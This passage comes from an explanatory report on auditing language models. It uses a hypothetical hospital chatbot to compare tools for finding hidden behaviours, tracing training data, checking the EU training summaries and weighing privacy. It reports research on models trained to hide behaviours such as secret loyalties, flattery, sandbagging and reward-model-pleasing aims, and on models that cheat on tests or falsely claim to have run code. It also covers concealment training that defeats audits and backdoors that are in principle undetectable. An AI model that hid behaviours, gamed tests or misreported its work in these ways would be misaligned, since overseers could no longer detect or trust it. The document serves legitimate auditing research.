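Here p is the probability the base model gives when both that version's weight difference and the add-on are applied. If the add-on works, an auditor can attach it to a new fine-tuned version and ask the same question.

The researchers tested the add-on on the remaining 100 versions, and an AI model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, answers averaged 4.76 with the add-on, 1.21 when the researchers asked the question without it, and 1.38 when the answers were guesses based on responses to 20 ordinary questions. The add-on also worked when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character, a kind of trigger that was absent from the add-on's training.

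The add-on did not work on other kinds of fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues trained a second add-on to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and it averaged 4.22 on that task. When they used each add-on on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22. They also trained an add-on to name the secret trigger code instead of the topic, and it got none of 100 right on any of the five models. They suggest that triggers may be hard to recover from a model, in the same way that a password is hard to recover when a program stores only a scrambled copy to check it against.

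The regulator would need to fine-tune the hospital chatbot's base model thousands of times to train such an add-on. Even then, the regulator might learn only that the chatbot discourages second opinions, not when it does so.

### AuditBench

These studies used different test models and scores. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrate it and to others through documents that describe it. They then used a milder or stronger form of further training to make the models less likely to reveal the behaviour when asked.

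The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
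| A helper model sets up many prompts in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many beginnings of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best tools black-box because they don't use activations or weights. However, using them requires control over the exact input, which a user of an ordinary chat window normally lacks.

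The white-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents. With the milder concealment training, the agent's average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with a white-box tool. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. With the stronger concealment training, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on both kinds of model. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

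Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model criticised regulation of AI, but only when the user mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a tool that describes activations in words raised this to 14, and having a helper model write openings for the target raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped expose it. But when the target wrote the user's messages, some of its invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. The regulator could use the same method, since the chatbot might write messages from patients who mention the rival hospital.

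AuditBench doesn't show how well comparing a model with its base model works, because none of its five white-box tools does this. Each of its models also had one deliberately planted behaviour, and behaviours that arise by accident from varied training may be harder to find.

Chat-based methods can miss a narrow behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five such methods detected a model's secret loyalty only when the auditor knew whom the model served. Knowing the conditions that activated the loyalty was not enough.

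### When a good tool doesn't help

Some tools in AuditBench produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them alone but did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tool. When it could prompt the target to continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it never tried the technique in two thirds of the runs. Its success rate was no better than with chat alone, although the same technique reached 58.0 per cent when a helper model wrote the openings.

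Other tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as when it had chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Steering the target towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated them.

The agent also struggled to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A white-box tool showed that the model's activations were related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. If the regulator's tools produced the words "referral" and "loyalty", an investigator might make the same mistake and ask about the hospital's referral forms.

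Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow this gap. Until then, an audit regime should judge a tool by how often investigators using it reach the right answer.

### Later results

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended Diff Interpretation Tuning to Llama 3.3 70B and trained the add-on on hundreds of fine-tuned models with much more varied behaviours. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time with this add-on, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool in their comparison. But Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0 per cent for their best tool, so the improvement may be very small.

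The add-on also made the model with 52 supposed preferences state 16 of them, up from two without it. The model never stated the overall aim of getting high scores from reward models.

False reports are a serious weakness, because Shenoy and colleagues found that the add-on often attributes behaviours from its own training to models that don't have them. When they checked for deliberate underperformance, it was reported in 33.0 per cent of answers from two models that had the behaviour and 15.8 per cent of answers from comparable models that didn't. The regulator should therefore treat any such report as a lead and test it by questioning the chatbot. *WaXup* (2026) reports that an add-on identifies AuditBench behaviours more often when it is also trained on extra models made by averaging the weights of several training models.

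These add-ons also work less well on behaviours that were already in the base model. In two tests, Shenoy and colleagues' add-on reported a behaviour in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when fine-tuning had introduced it after the add-on was trained, but in 8 and 10 per cent when the behaviour was in the base model from the start.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning tests for a behaviour that the auditor already suspects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, but updates only a small, random share of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need less training to show it everywhere. The measure is

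recovered share = behaviour score after training some weights / behaviour score after training all weights

The share of weights matters. With too few, no model learns the behaviour, and with too many, every model does.

Kane and colleagues first tested five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish these models from normal controls, but training 5 per cent of the weights distinguished them. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. The researchers had chosen those seven partly because their behaviour was easy to see, which made the test easier.

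The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training on 5 per cent of the add-on's weights gave a recovered share of 0.64 for this behaviour, and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search for prompts had also found some that led to the false claims but none that led to the other two behaviours.

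If a patient complained that the chatbot had talked her out of a second opinion, the regulator could write a few hundred examples of a chatbot doing this and train copies of the chatbot and the base model on them. The regulator would not need to know that the rival hospital's name mattered. But a medical chatbot might learn any medical reply faster than its base model, so the regulator should also try some medical behaviours it has no reason to suspect. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

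No search can rule out every hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the weights. Those assumptions are unproven, but Petrowitsch and colleagues accepted in November 2026 that backdoors can in principle be undetectable. The 2022 proof for full access covers only a few kinds of model, according to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). Later work extends it to some language models, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes those later constructions as far from practical.

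## Which audit questions cannot be answered without the data?

Suppose the regulator finds that the chatbot talks patients out of second opinions whenever they mention the rival hospital. The regulator would then want to know where this behavior came from. One of the hospital's doctors may have written such replies for years, or an outsider may have slipped a few into the training data. The regulator can't tell which happened from the weights, because an example changes them in the same way no matter who wrote it.

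### What the weights never record

The gradient depends on the example's content and the current weights, not on the example's history. In the one-weight model from the first section, pairing the input 2 with the output 6 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8 whether the developer bought the example or stole it. Identical messages from two patients also have the same effect on the chatbot, even if only one patient consented. Extraction might prove that the hospital used a message, but the regulator would have to look for consent in the hospital's files.

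Filtering leaves no direct record in the weights either. A message that the hospital deleted before training never produced a gradient, so the weights are the same as if the patient had never sent it. If the chatbot knows little about HIV, the hospital may have removed the clinic's messages as it promised, or it may have had very few to begin with. To tell which, the regulator would need the unfiltered data, or the filtering software and its logs.

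Auditors also cannot establish without the data that a text was absent from training, because extraction and membership tests can miss texts that were included. They are especially likely to miss a reworded exam. Suppose the hospital advertises that its chatbot scored 90 per cent on a medical exam, and the training data contained the same questions in different words. The chatbot might not predict the official wording unusually well, so a membership test could miss the leak. The regulator could write new questions and see whether the score falls, but it might fall only because the new questions are harder. With the data, the regulator could search for questions with the same meaning as those in the exam and read them.

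*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even the full dataset reveals little about why the developer chose its contents. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run programs that collect web pages for training, but outsiders don't know what rules determine which pages these programs visit first. Orr cites research showing that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

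### A contest to find a hidden aim

Data can also help with questions that the weights might answer in principle. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues held a contest using the previous section's model with 52 supposed preferences of reward models. Four human teams tried to discover its hidden aim, which was to get high scores from reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. Four results are too few to measure how much the training data helped, since auditors differ in skill and no team can repeat the contest once it knows the answer.

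Researchers can have AI agents repeat the contest as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools to examine its activations, and search the training data by meaning. A single agent found the hidden aim 13 per cent of the time, and often fixated on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. However, the researchers had used this contest to develop the agent, so its success rate might be lower elsewhere.

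Methods that don't use the data, such as Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, have found only parts of the answer. Kocher and colleagues' comparison with the base model revealed the word "Kotlin", but the full planted belief was that reward models penalize nullable types, a feature for handling missing values, in Kotlin code. An auditor with the training documents could search them for "Kotlin" and might find the whole belief written out.

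None of the AuditBench tools searches the training data either, but the AuditBench models have different hidden behaviours, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had five models but did not know how the developers had trained them. They correctly judged whether a model was hiding its abilities in only one case, and in two once they could fine-tune the models.

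These contests may make searching the data look more useful than it would be in a real audit. For half of the AuditBench models, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 40,000 documents per behaviour that describe it outright, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues. An auditor who found one of these documents could read the answer in it. By contrast, none of the hospital's messages states that the chatbot discourages second opinions, so the regulator would have to search for the rival hospital's name, read the doctors' replies and notice the pattern.

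### Searching a published corpus

When a developer publishes everything, as with the OLMo models, an auditor can compare a model's answer with all of its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this. The training data for the largest model it covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool is fast because it uses a sorted index. Take the text "patient reports chest pain". It has four endings, which in alphabetical order are:

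- chest pain
- pain
- patient reports chest pain
- reports chest pain

Every phrase in the text is the start of one of these endings, so finding a phrase in the sorted list is like looking up a word in a dictionary. A computer that halves the range at each step needs only about 42 steps to search 4.6 trillion endings.

OLMoTrace finds the longest runs of words in a model's answer that also appear in the training data. It keeps the runs made of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one. This took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens.

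An OLMo model correctly solved a competition problem about counting the ways to choose four things from ten. OLMoTrace found the same calculation, including the result of 210, word for word in the data from the model's later training. An auditor who saw only the correct answer might have overestimated the model's arithmetic. But the match doesn't prove that the model copied the calculation, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a match caused an answer. Many matches are also only loosely relevant. An OpenAI model graded the top document for each answer for relevance from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.82.

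If a search finds nothing, the exact phrase is not in the published data. No test on the weights can establish this. But the data may still contain a paraphrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers, which break up the matching text. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool's score for ranking the true source near the top was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method's. A regulator looking for reworded exam questions would need a search that compares meanings.

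### The EU's public summary

Most developers don't publish their training data, but Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The developer of the hospital's base model might therefore have to publish a summary.

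The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The template's three parts cover the model and its developer, the sources of the data, and how the developer processed it. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that SmolLM3, a small open model, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both fall into the top band. Developers must also say whether they used licensed data, user data and several other kinds, but not how much of each. For web data they collected, they list the top 10 per cent of domain names by volume.

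Developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted in December 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only a short description of their training data. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and graded all five on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had filled in a field and whether the answer was clear.

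| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The form has a question about whether the developer used public data. For that question, Microsoft wrote in its document only that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its official summary.

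The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Many more summaries appeared around that time, including OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated 29 July. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count when enforcement began. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and reported that the AI Office was investigating compliance.

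The additional summaries give little more detail about disputed data. On enforcement day, the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the same description of data types and quantities for all later releases of that model, so an auditor can't use it to find out what data OpenAI added between releases.

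Maynard notes that nobody outside the company checks the answers against the data. A developer could earn an A for a form that was clear and complete but false. Even if the hospital filled in the same form truthfully, it could report using private data without saying which clinic the messages came from.

### Proving which data produced the weights

An auditor who receives a dataset needs to know that it is the one the developer used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over a full record of the training run. This includes the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

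The most direct test is to repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the result with the developer's:

error = ‖repeated weights − reported weights‖ / average distance moved

Suppose the record shows the toy model's single weight moving from 1 to 1.8, and the auditor's repeat ends at 1.81. The weight moved 0.8 in one run and 0.81 in the other, so the error is 0.01/0.805, or about 1 per cent. Differences between computers could explain that. If the developer had secretly added examples and reported a weight of 2.2, while the auditor's repeat ended at 1.8, the weight would have moved 1.2 in one run and 0.8 in the other, so the error would be 0.4/1, or 40 per cent.

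Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training, so the auditor repeats only a few stretches. To choose them, Choi and colleagues use a cheaper test based on memorization:

memorization = average loss on unused examples − loss on this example

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models, this figure was usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example, and declined afterwards. If the figure does not jump where the record places an example, the developer may have made up the checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the data this way and checking the data's order adds about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training.

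The check on the order guards against forged records, in which different data lead to the same weights. The developer first computes a hash of every example, a short code that changes unpredictably if even one character changes. The hashes determine the random starting weights and the order of the training data. A developer who later replaces an example gets a completely different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints. Choi and colleagues do not prove that this defeats every forgery, and they describe their tests as an initial proposal.

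The protocol's main weakness is data that the developer used but left out of the record, because the auditor can't measure memorization of those examples. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent of data from a different source to one stretch of training, the weights moved unusually far, and repeating that stretch of training exposed the addition. But a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection, so they say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. If the hospital had added 20 messages from its HIV clinic to tens of thousands of others and left them out of the record, the record could well pass. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance.

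The auditor has to see almost everything the developer wants to protect, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes similar checks for a public data trust and predicts that commercial concerns will make developers hesitate. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could give the auditor only hashes of the data and weights, and load the originals onto an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

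### Queries to data the developer keeps

A developer could also keep the data and let the auditor search it. Liu and colleagues write that any provider with a model's full training data can use OLMoTrace. The hospital could install such a tool on its own computers and let the regulator query it to look for the patient's message or count the messages that name an HIV drug.

The regulator would not know whether the tool was searching the real training data or a copy from which the hospital had removed the HIV clinic's messages. Carlini and colleagues had to trust OpenAI in the same way when it searched GPT-2's training data for them. The regulator could use the weights as a partial check. If the chatbot reproduces a long and distinctive passage and the search finds no match, the copy is probably incomplete. This would detect a removal only if the chatbot had memorized the missing text and the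 regulator had managed to extract it. A hash of the whole dataset, published before the audit, would make later changes detectable, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the hospital trained the chatbot on that dataset.

The hospital would also have to decide how much text each search returns. OLMoTrace shows 80 tokens around each match and up to 500 on request, and a hospital search that showed as much could expose other patients' messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make personal information in training data easier to find. The hospital could return only the number of matches, but a count of messages that mention HIV would include those from patients who asked their family doctor about a test. To count only messages from the HIV clinic, the regulator would need to search the hospital's record of where each message came from, which the hospital may have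 deleted before training.

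## What does an audit of the weights do to privacy?

Testing the weights could expose patients' messages, as could searching the hospital's data. To show that the chatbot reveals private messages, the regulator has to make it reveal some. The regulator then holds medical details about people who never agreed to the audit. If the weights are public, anyone who learns which prompts the regulator used can get the same details.

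### How much personal data comes out

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) measured extraction rates in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (personally identifiable information). They collected web pages containing email addresses, phone numbers or Twitter handles. They gave seven open models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights the 200 tokens before each of these details and counted how often the model continued with that exact detail. The table shows the percentage that four of the models got right, out of 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 handles.

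| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Twitter handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 15.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |

In Nazare and colleagues' tests, phone numbers leaked at the highest rate of any type of detail in five of the seven models. The paper's claim that handles leak the most and phone numbers the least is true only of the raw counts, and three times as many handles as phone numbers were tested.

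These rates may be too high, because the study had no matched controls to show how many of the details a model could have guessed. But all seven models are small, and larger models usually memorize more.

The test also assumes that the attacker has the exact text that came before the detail. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased that text, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles. Faithful translation reduced leaks less. Given Italian translations, Llama 3.2 3B still produced 91 per cent as many handles as it did in English. A developer that tests for leaks only in the original language could underestimate the risk.

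For the hospital's chatbot, a relative who has the beginning of a patient's message is therefore a greater threat than a stranger who knows roughly what she wrote.

Some patients are also more exposed than others. Repetition greatly increases the risk, as Tan and colleagues found with planted identification numbers, and unusual content increases it too. Oualha (2025) notes in *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* that models tend to memorize rare or unique classes, which makes minorities easy targets. A model can predict a typical message about a sore throat from thousands of similar ones, but it can predict the details of a very rare disease only by storing them. A patient who writes every week about such a disease is exposed by both the repetition and the rarity.

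Fine-tuning data deserves particular attention because it is small enough for the weights to hold much of it, and developers often train on it several times. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the law professor Pesch (2025) argues that a privacy assessment of a specialised model should focus on this data, unless fine-tuning makes the pre-training data easier to extract.

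Pesch also warns that models invent false statements about real people. If the chatbot writes that a named local teacher has HIV, publishing that text could harm the teacher whether it came from a patient's message or the chatbot made it up. The regulator often can't tell which, so it has to protect both kinds of text.

### Are the weights themselves personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If the weights contain such information, an organisation that stores or shares them has duties under the GDPR, and patients may have a right to have their data erased from the weights. If the weights don't contain it, the GDPR still covers the training and the chatbot's outputs, but not the weights file.

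Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, took the second view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). It reasoned that a language model splits text into tokens and stores only the relationships between them. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments relates to a person. Denmark's authority had reached a similar conclusion, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

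The HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted training data, but doubted that this changed the legal position. A matching output could be a coincidence, and checking required the training data. EU case law also counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, and the HmbBfDI thought extraction might meet neither condition.

The argument about fragments is weak, because a text file also consists of letters that mean nothing individually. The important question is whether someone can put the information back together, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues showed that this is sometimes possible when they extracted a near-complete copy of *Harry Potter*. The argument about effort is stronger, but it depends on the model. Anyone can download the hospital's chatbot, and a patient can check a match against her own messages without seeing the rest of the data.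 *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that a model that has memorized personal data could be personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, rejected a general answer to whether models trained on personal data are anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Such a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is "insignificant" both how likely someone is to extract that person's data directly from the model and how likely someone is to obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required, and the technology and additional information available.

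The EDPB adds that this assessment should consider direct access to the model, and that a public model may need tougher testing than one only employees can use. The hospital published its weights, so it faces the tougher testing. It also can't rely on a low average risk of extraction. If one patient's messages are easy to extract, the chatbot isn't anonymous, even if the other patients' messages are safe.

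Whether a model contains personal data also matters after unlawful training. If the hospital trained the model on messages without a legal basis but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, as long as operating it involves no personal data. If the model still contains personal data, another clinic that wants to use it should first check whether the hospital trained it lawfully.

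Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, has since changed its position. It wrote in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, that the EDPB's opinion replaces the authority's own 2024 theses. The HmbBfDI now focuses on safeguards in the system around a model. For example, it approved LLMoin, a chatbot for public employees, partly because of the chatbot's filters and limited group of users. Neither safeguard would protect the hospital's patients, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without filters.

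Opinion remains divided on whether language models are anonymous. Germany's federal data protection authority consulted companies, researchers and others in 2025 and evaluated 30 submissions. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, report that one sixth considered language models never anonymous, one sixth considered them always anonymous, and two thirds wanted to decide according to the risk. More than half of the submissions came from business, so these shares don't measure expert opinion.

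A planned reform of the GDPR may not settle the question. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), but their text would state explicitly that developers may rely on a "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking for consent. In 2025, a court in Cologne accepted this basis for Meta's training (Freshfields, 2025). The campaign group noyb says the change would create "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). The reform is not yet law, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

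### Do the weights contain copies?

Copyright courts have faced a similar question. In November 2025, two courts reached different results within a week.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered whether the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which had not taken place in the UK. The judge held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not an infringing copy, even if the developer trained it on them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

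In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store learned patterns, not particular texts. The Munich court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law. It ruled out coincidence because the matching passages were too long and complex. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the music news report *KI-Urteil* (2026).

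The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs. A London court might decide differently about a model that reproduces a whole book, and a Munich court might find no copy in a model that reproduces nothing.

The Munich court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. GEMA alleged that Suno had stored six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", in a form barely distinguishable from the originals (ntv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court found that Suno owes damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026), but this ruling was not final either.

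These cases are about copyright, which protects wording, so they don't decide whether weights are personal data. Privacy law protects the information itself. If the chatbot tells a stranger in new words that a named patient has HIV, it reveals her diagnosis without copying any text.

### Limiting what one record can change

A developer can reduce these risks during training. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one additional message. Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

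P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The probabilities come from random choices during training. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

For example, let S be all the models on which the regulator's membership test for the patient's message is positive. Suppose the test is positive for 1 per cent of models trained without the message (its false-positive rate). If ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, the test can be positive for at most e¹ × 1 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent, of models trained with it. This limit applies to any test with the same false-positive rate, however much computing power or outside knowledge the tester has.

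| ε | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | almost 100% |

A developer's statement that it used differential privacy means little without the value of ε. A model trained with ε = 8 may still leak very little in practice, but the guarantee does not rule out a nearly perfect test of whether a particular record was in the training data.

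The usual method for protecting privacy during training shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients at each step. In the one-weight model from the first section, the example's gradient was −16 and moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. With a limit of 5, the gradient becomes −5 and moves the weight only to 1.25. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the gradient then shifts the weight by about 0.5 in either direction. An auditor who sees a final weight of 1.4 can't tell whether the developer used the example or the noise alone moved the weight.

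The noise matters less when each step uses thousands of examples, because the directions the examples share add up. The model can still learn what chest pain usually means, but it learns little from a side effect that only one patient reported. This is partly why differential privacy makes models less useful. Nazare and colleagues also describe it as costly.

The hospital would have to decide what counts as one record. If it protects single messages with ε = 0.1, a patient who sent 20 messages has a combined ε of 2, and e² is about 7.4. To give every patient the same protection, the hospital should treat all of a patient's messages as one record. Even then, the guarantee would not cover what other people wrote about her, such as her mother's message about her illness.

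### What this costs the audit

Differential privacy protects the patient from strangers, but it also stops her from proving that the hospital used her message. If ε is 1, a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate will miss her message at least 97 per cent of the time. A hospital that broke its promise about the HIV clinic could use differential privacy to make any single message from the clinic almost impossible to detect.

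Differential privacy may leave properties of the whole dataset visible. The combined ε grows with the number of records, so the ε for 2,000 messages from the HIV clinic would be 2,000 times the ε for one message, which is too large to protect them in practice. The regulator could still look for signs of the clinic, or estimate the share of women by sampling the chatbot's outputs. If the clinic contributed only 20 messages, the noise might hide them.

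The regulator can't confirm from the weights that the hospital used differential privacy, because the guarantee describes the training procedure and not one finished model. It would need the training code and logs, and some assurance that they belong to the released model. But a test can show that a claimed ε is too low. Suppose the hospital planted random numbers in its data before training, and the regulator can detect 30 per cent of them at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. If δ is negligible and there are enough numbers to measure both rates reliably, then

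ε ≥ log(0.30 / 0.01) ≈ 3.4

A claim of ε = 1 would then be false. If the regulator detects none of the numbers, the claim could still be false, because a better test might have found them.

### Removing a patient's message afterwards

If a patient asks the hospital to erase her data, the surest method is to delete her messages and retrain the model. The hospital would have to repeat only the fine-tuning, but retraining a large base model might take its developer months. Oualha describes an alternative in which the developer trains separate sub-models on different parts of the data and combines their answers, so deleting a message requires retraining only the sub-model that used it. Other methods adjust the existing weights to approximate what they would have been without the message, which is quicker but may leave traces of it.

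The regulator can sometimes show that a removal failed. If the chatbot still completes a long, distinctive passage from the patient's message, either the message is still in the weights or the chatbot learned the passage elsewhere. If it no longer completes the passage, the hospital may have removed the message or only trained the chatbot not to repeat it. Fine-tuning a copy might bring the text back, but if it doesn't, the regulator still can't tell which happened. The regulator should also test in other languages, since Nazare and colleagues cite research in which facts deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese.

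Removal can also create new risks. Pesch warns that removing some people's data can make the remaining data easier to extract. And if the hospital publishes a second version without the patient's messages, it can't recall copies of the first that people have already downloaded, so anyone who kept one can compare the two versions. The differences may point to the messages she wanted removed, just as a comparison with the base model gives clues about the fine-tuning data.

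In the German consultation, 76 per cent of answers on this subject favoured filtering a system's inputs and outputs instead of changing the model. Bortnikov and Gosten summarise filtering as the only practical option at present, though one that treats only the symptoms. It isn't an option for published weights.

### Handing over the data or the weights

Giving the regulator the weights instead of the dataset exposes mainly what the chatbot memorized, rather than everyone in the dataset. Suppose the hospital trained the chatbot on 20,000 messages, and the chatbot can complete 5 per cent of them when given their actual beginnings. An inspector with the dataset could read all 20,000 messages, while one with only the weights could recover about 1,000 and would have to supply the beginnings. Sampling from the chatbot without those beginnings would probably produce fewer.

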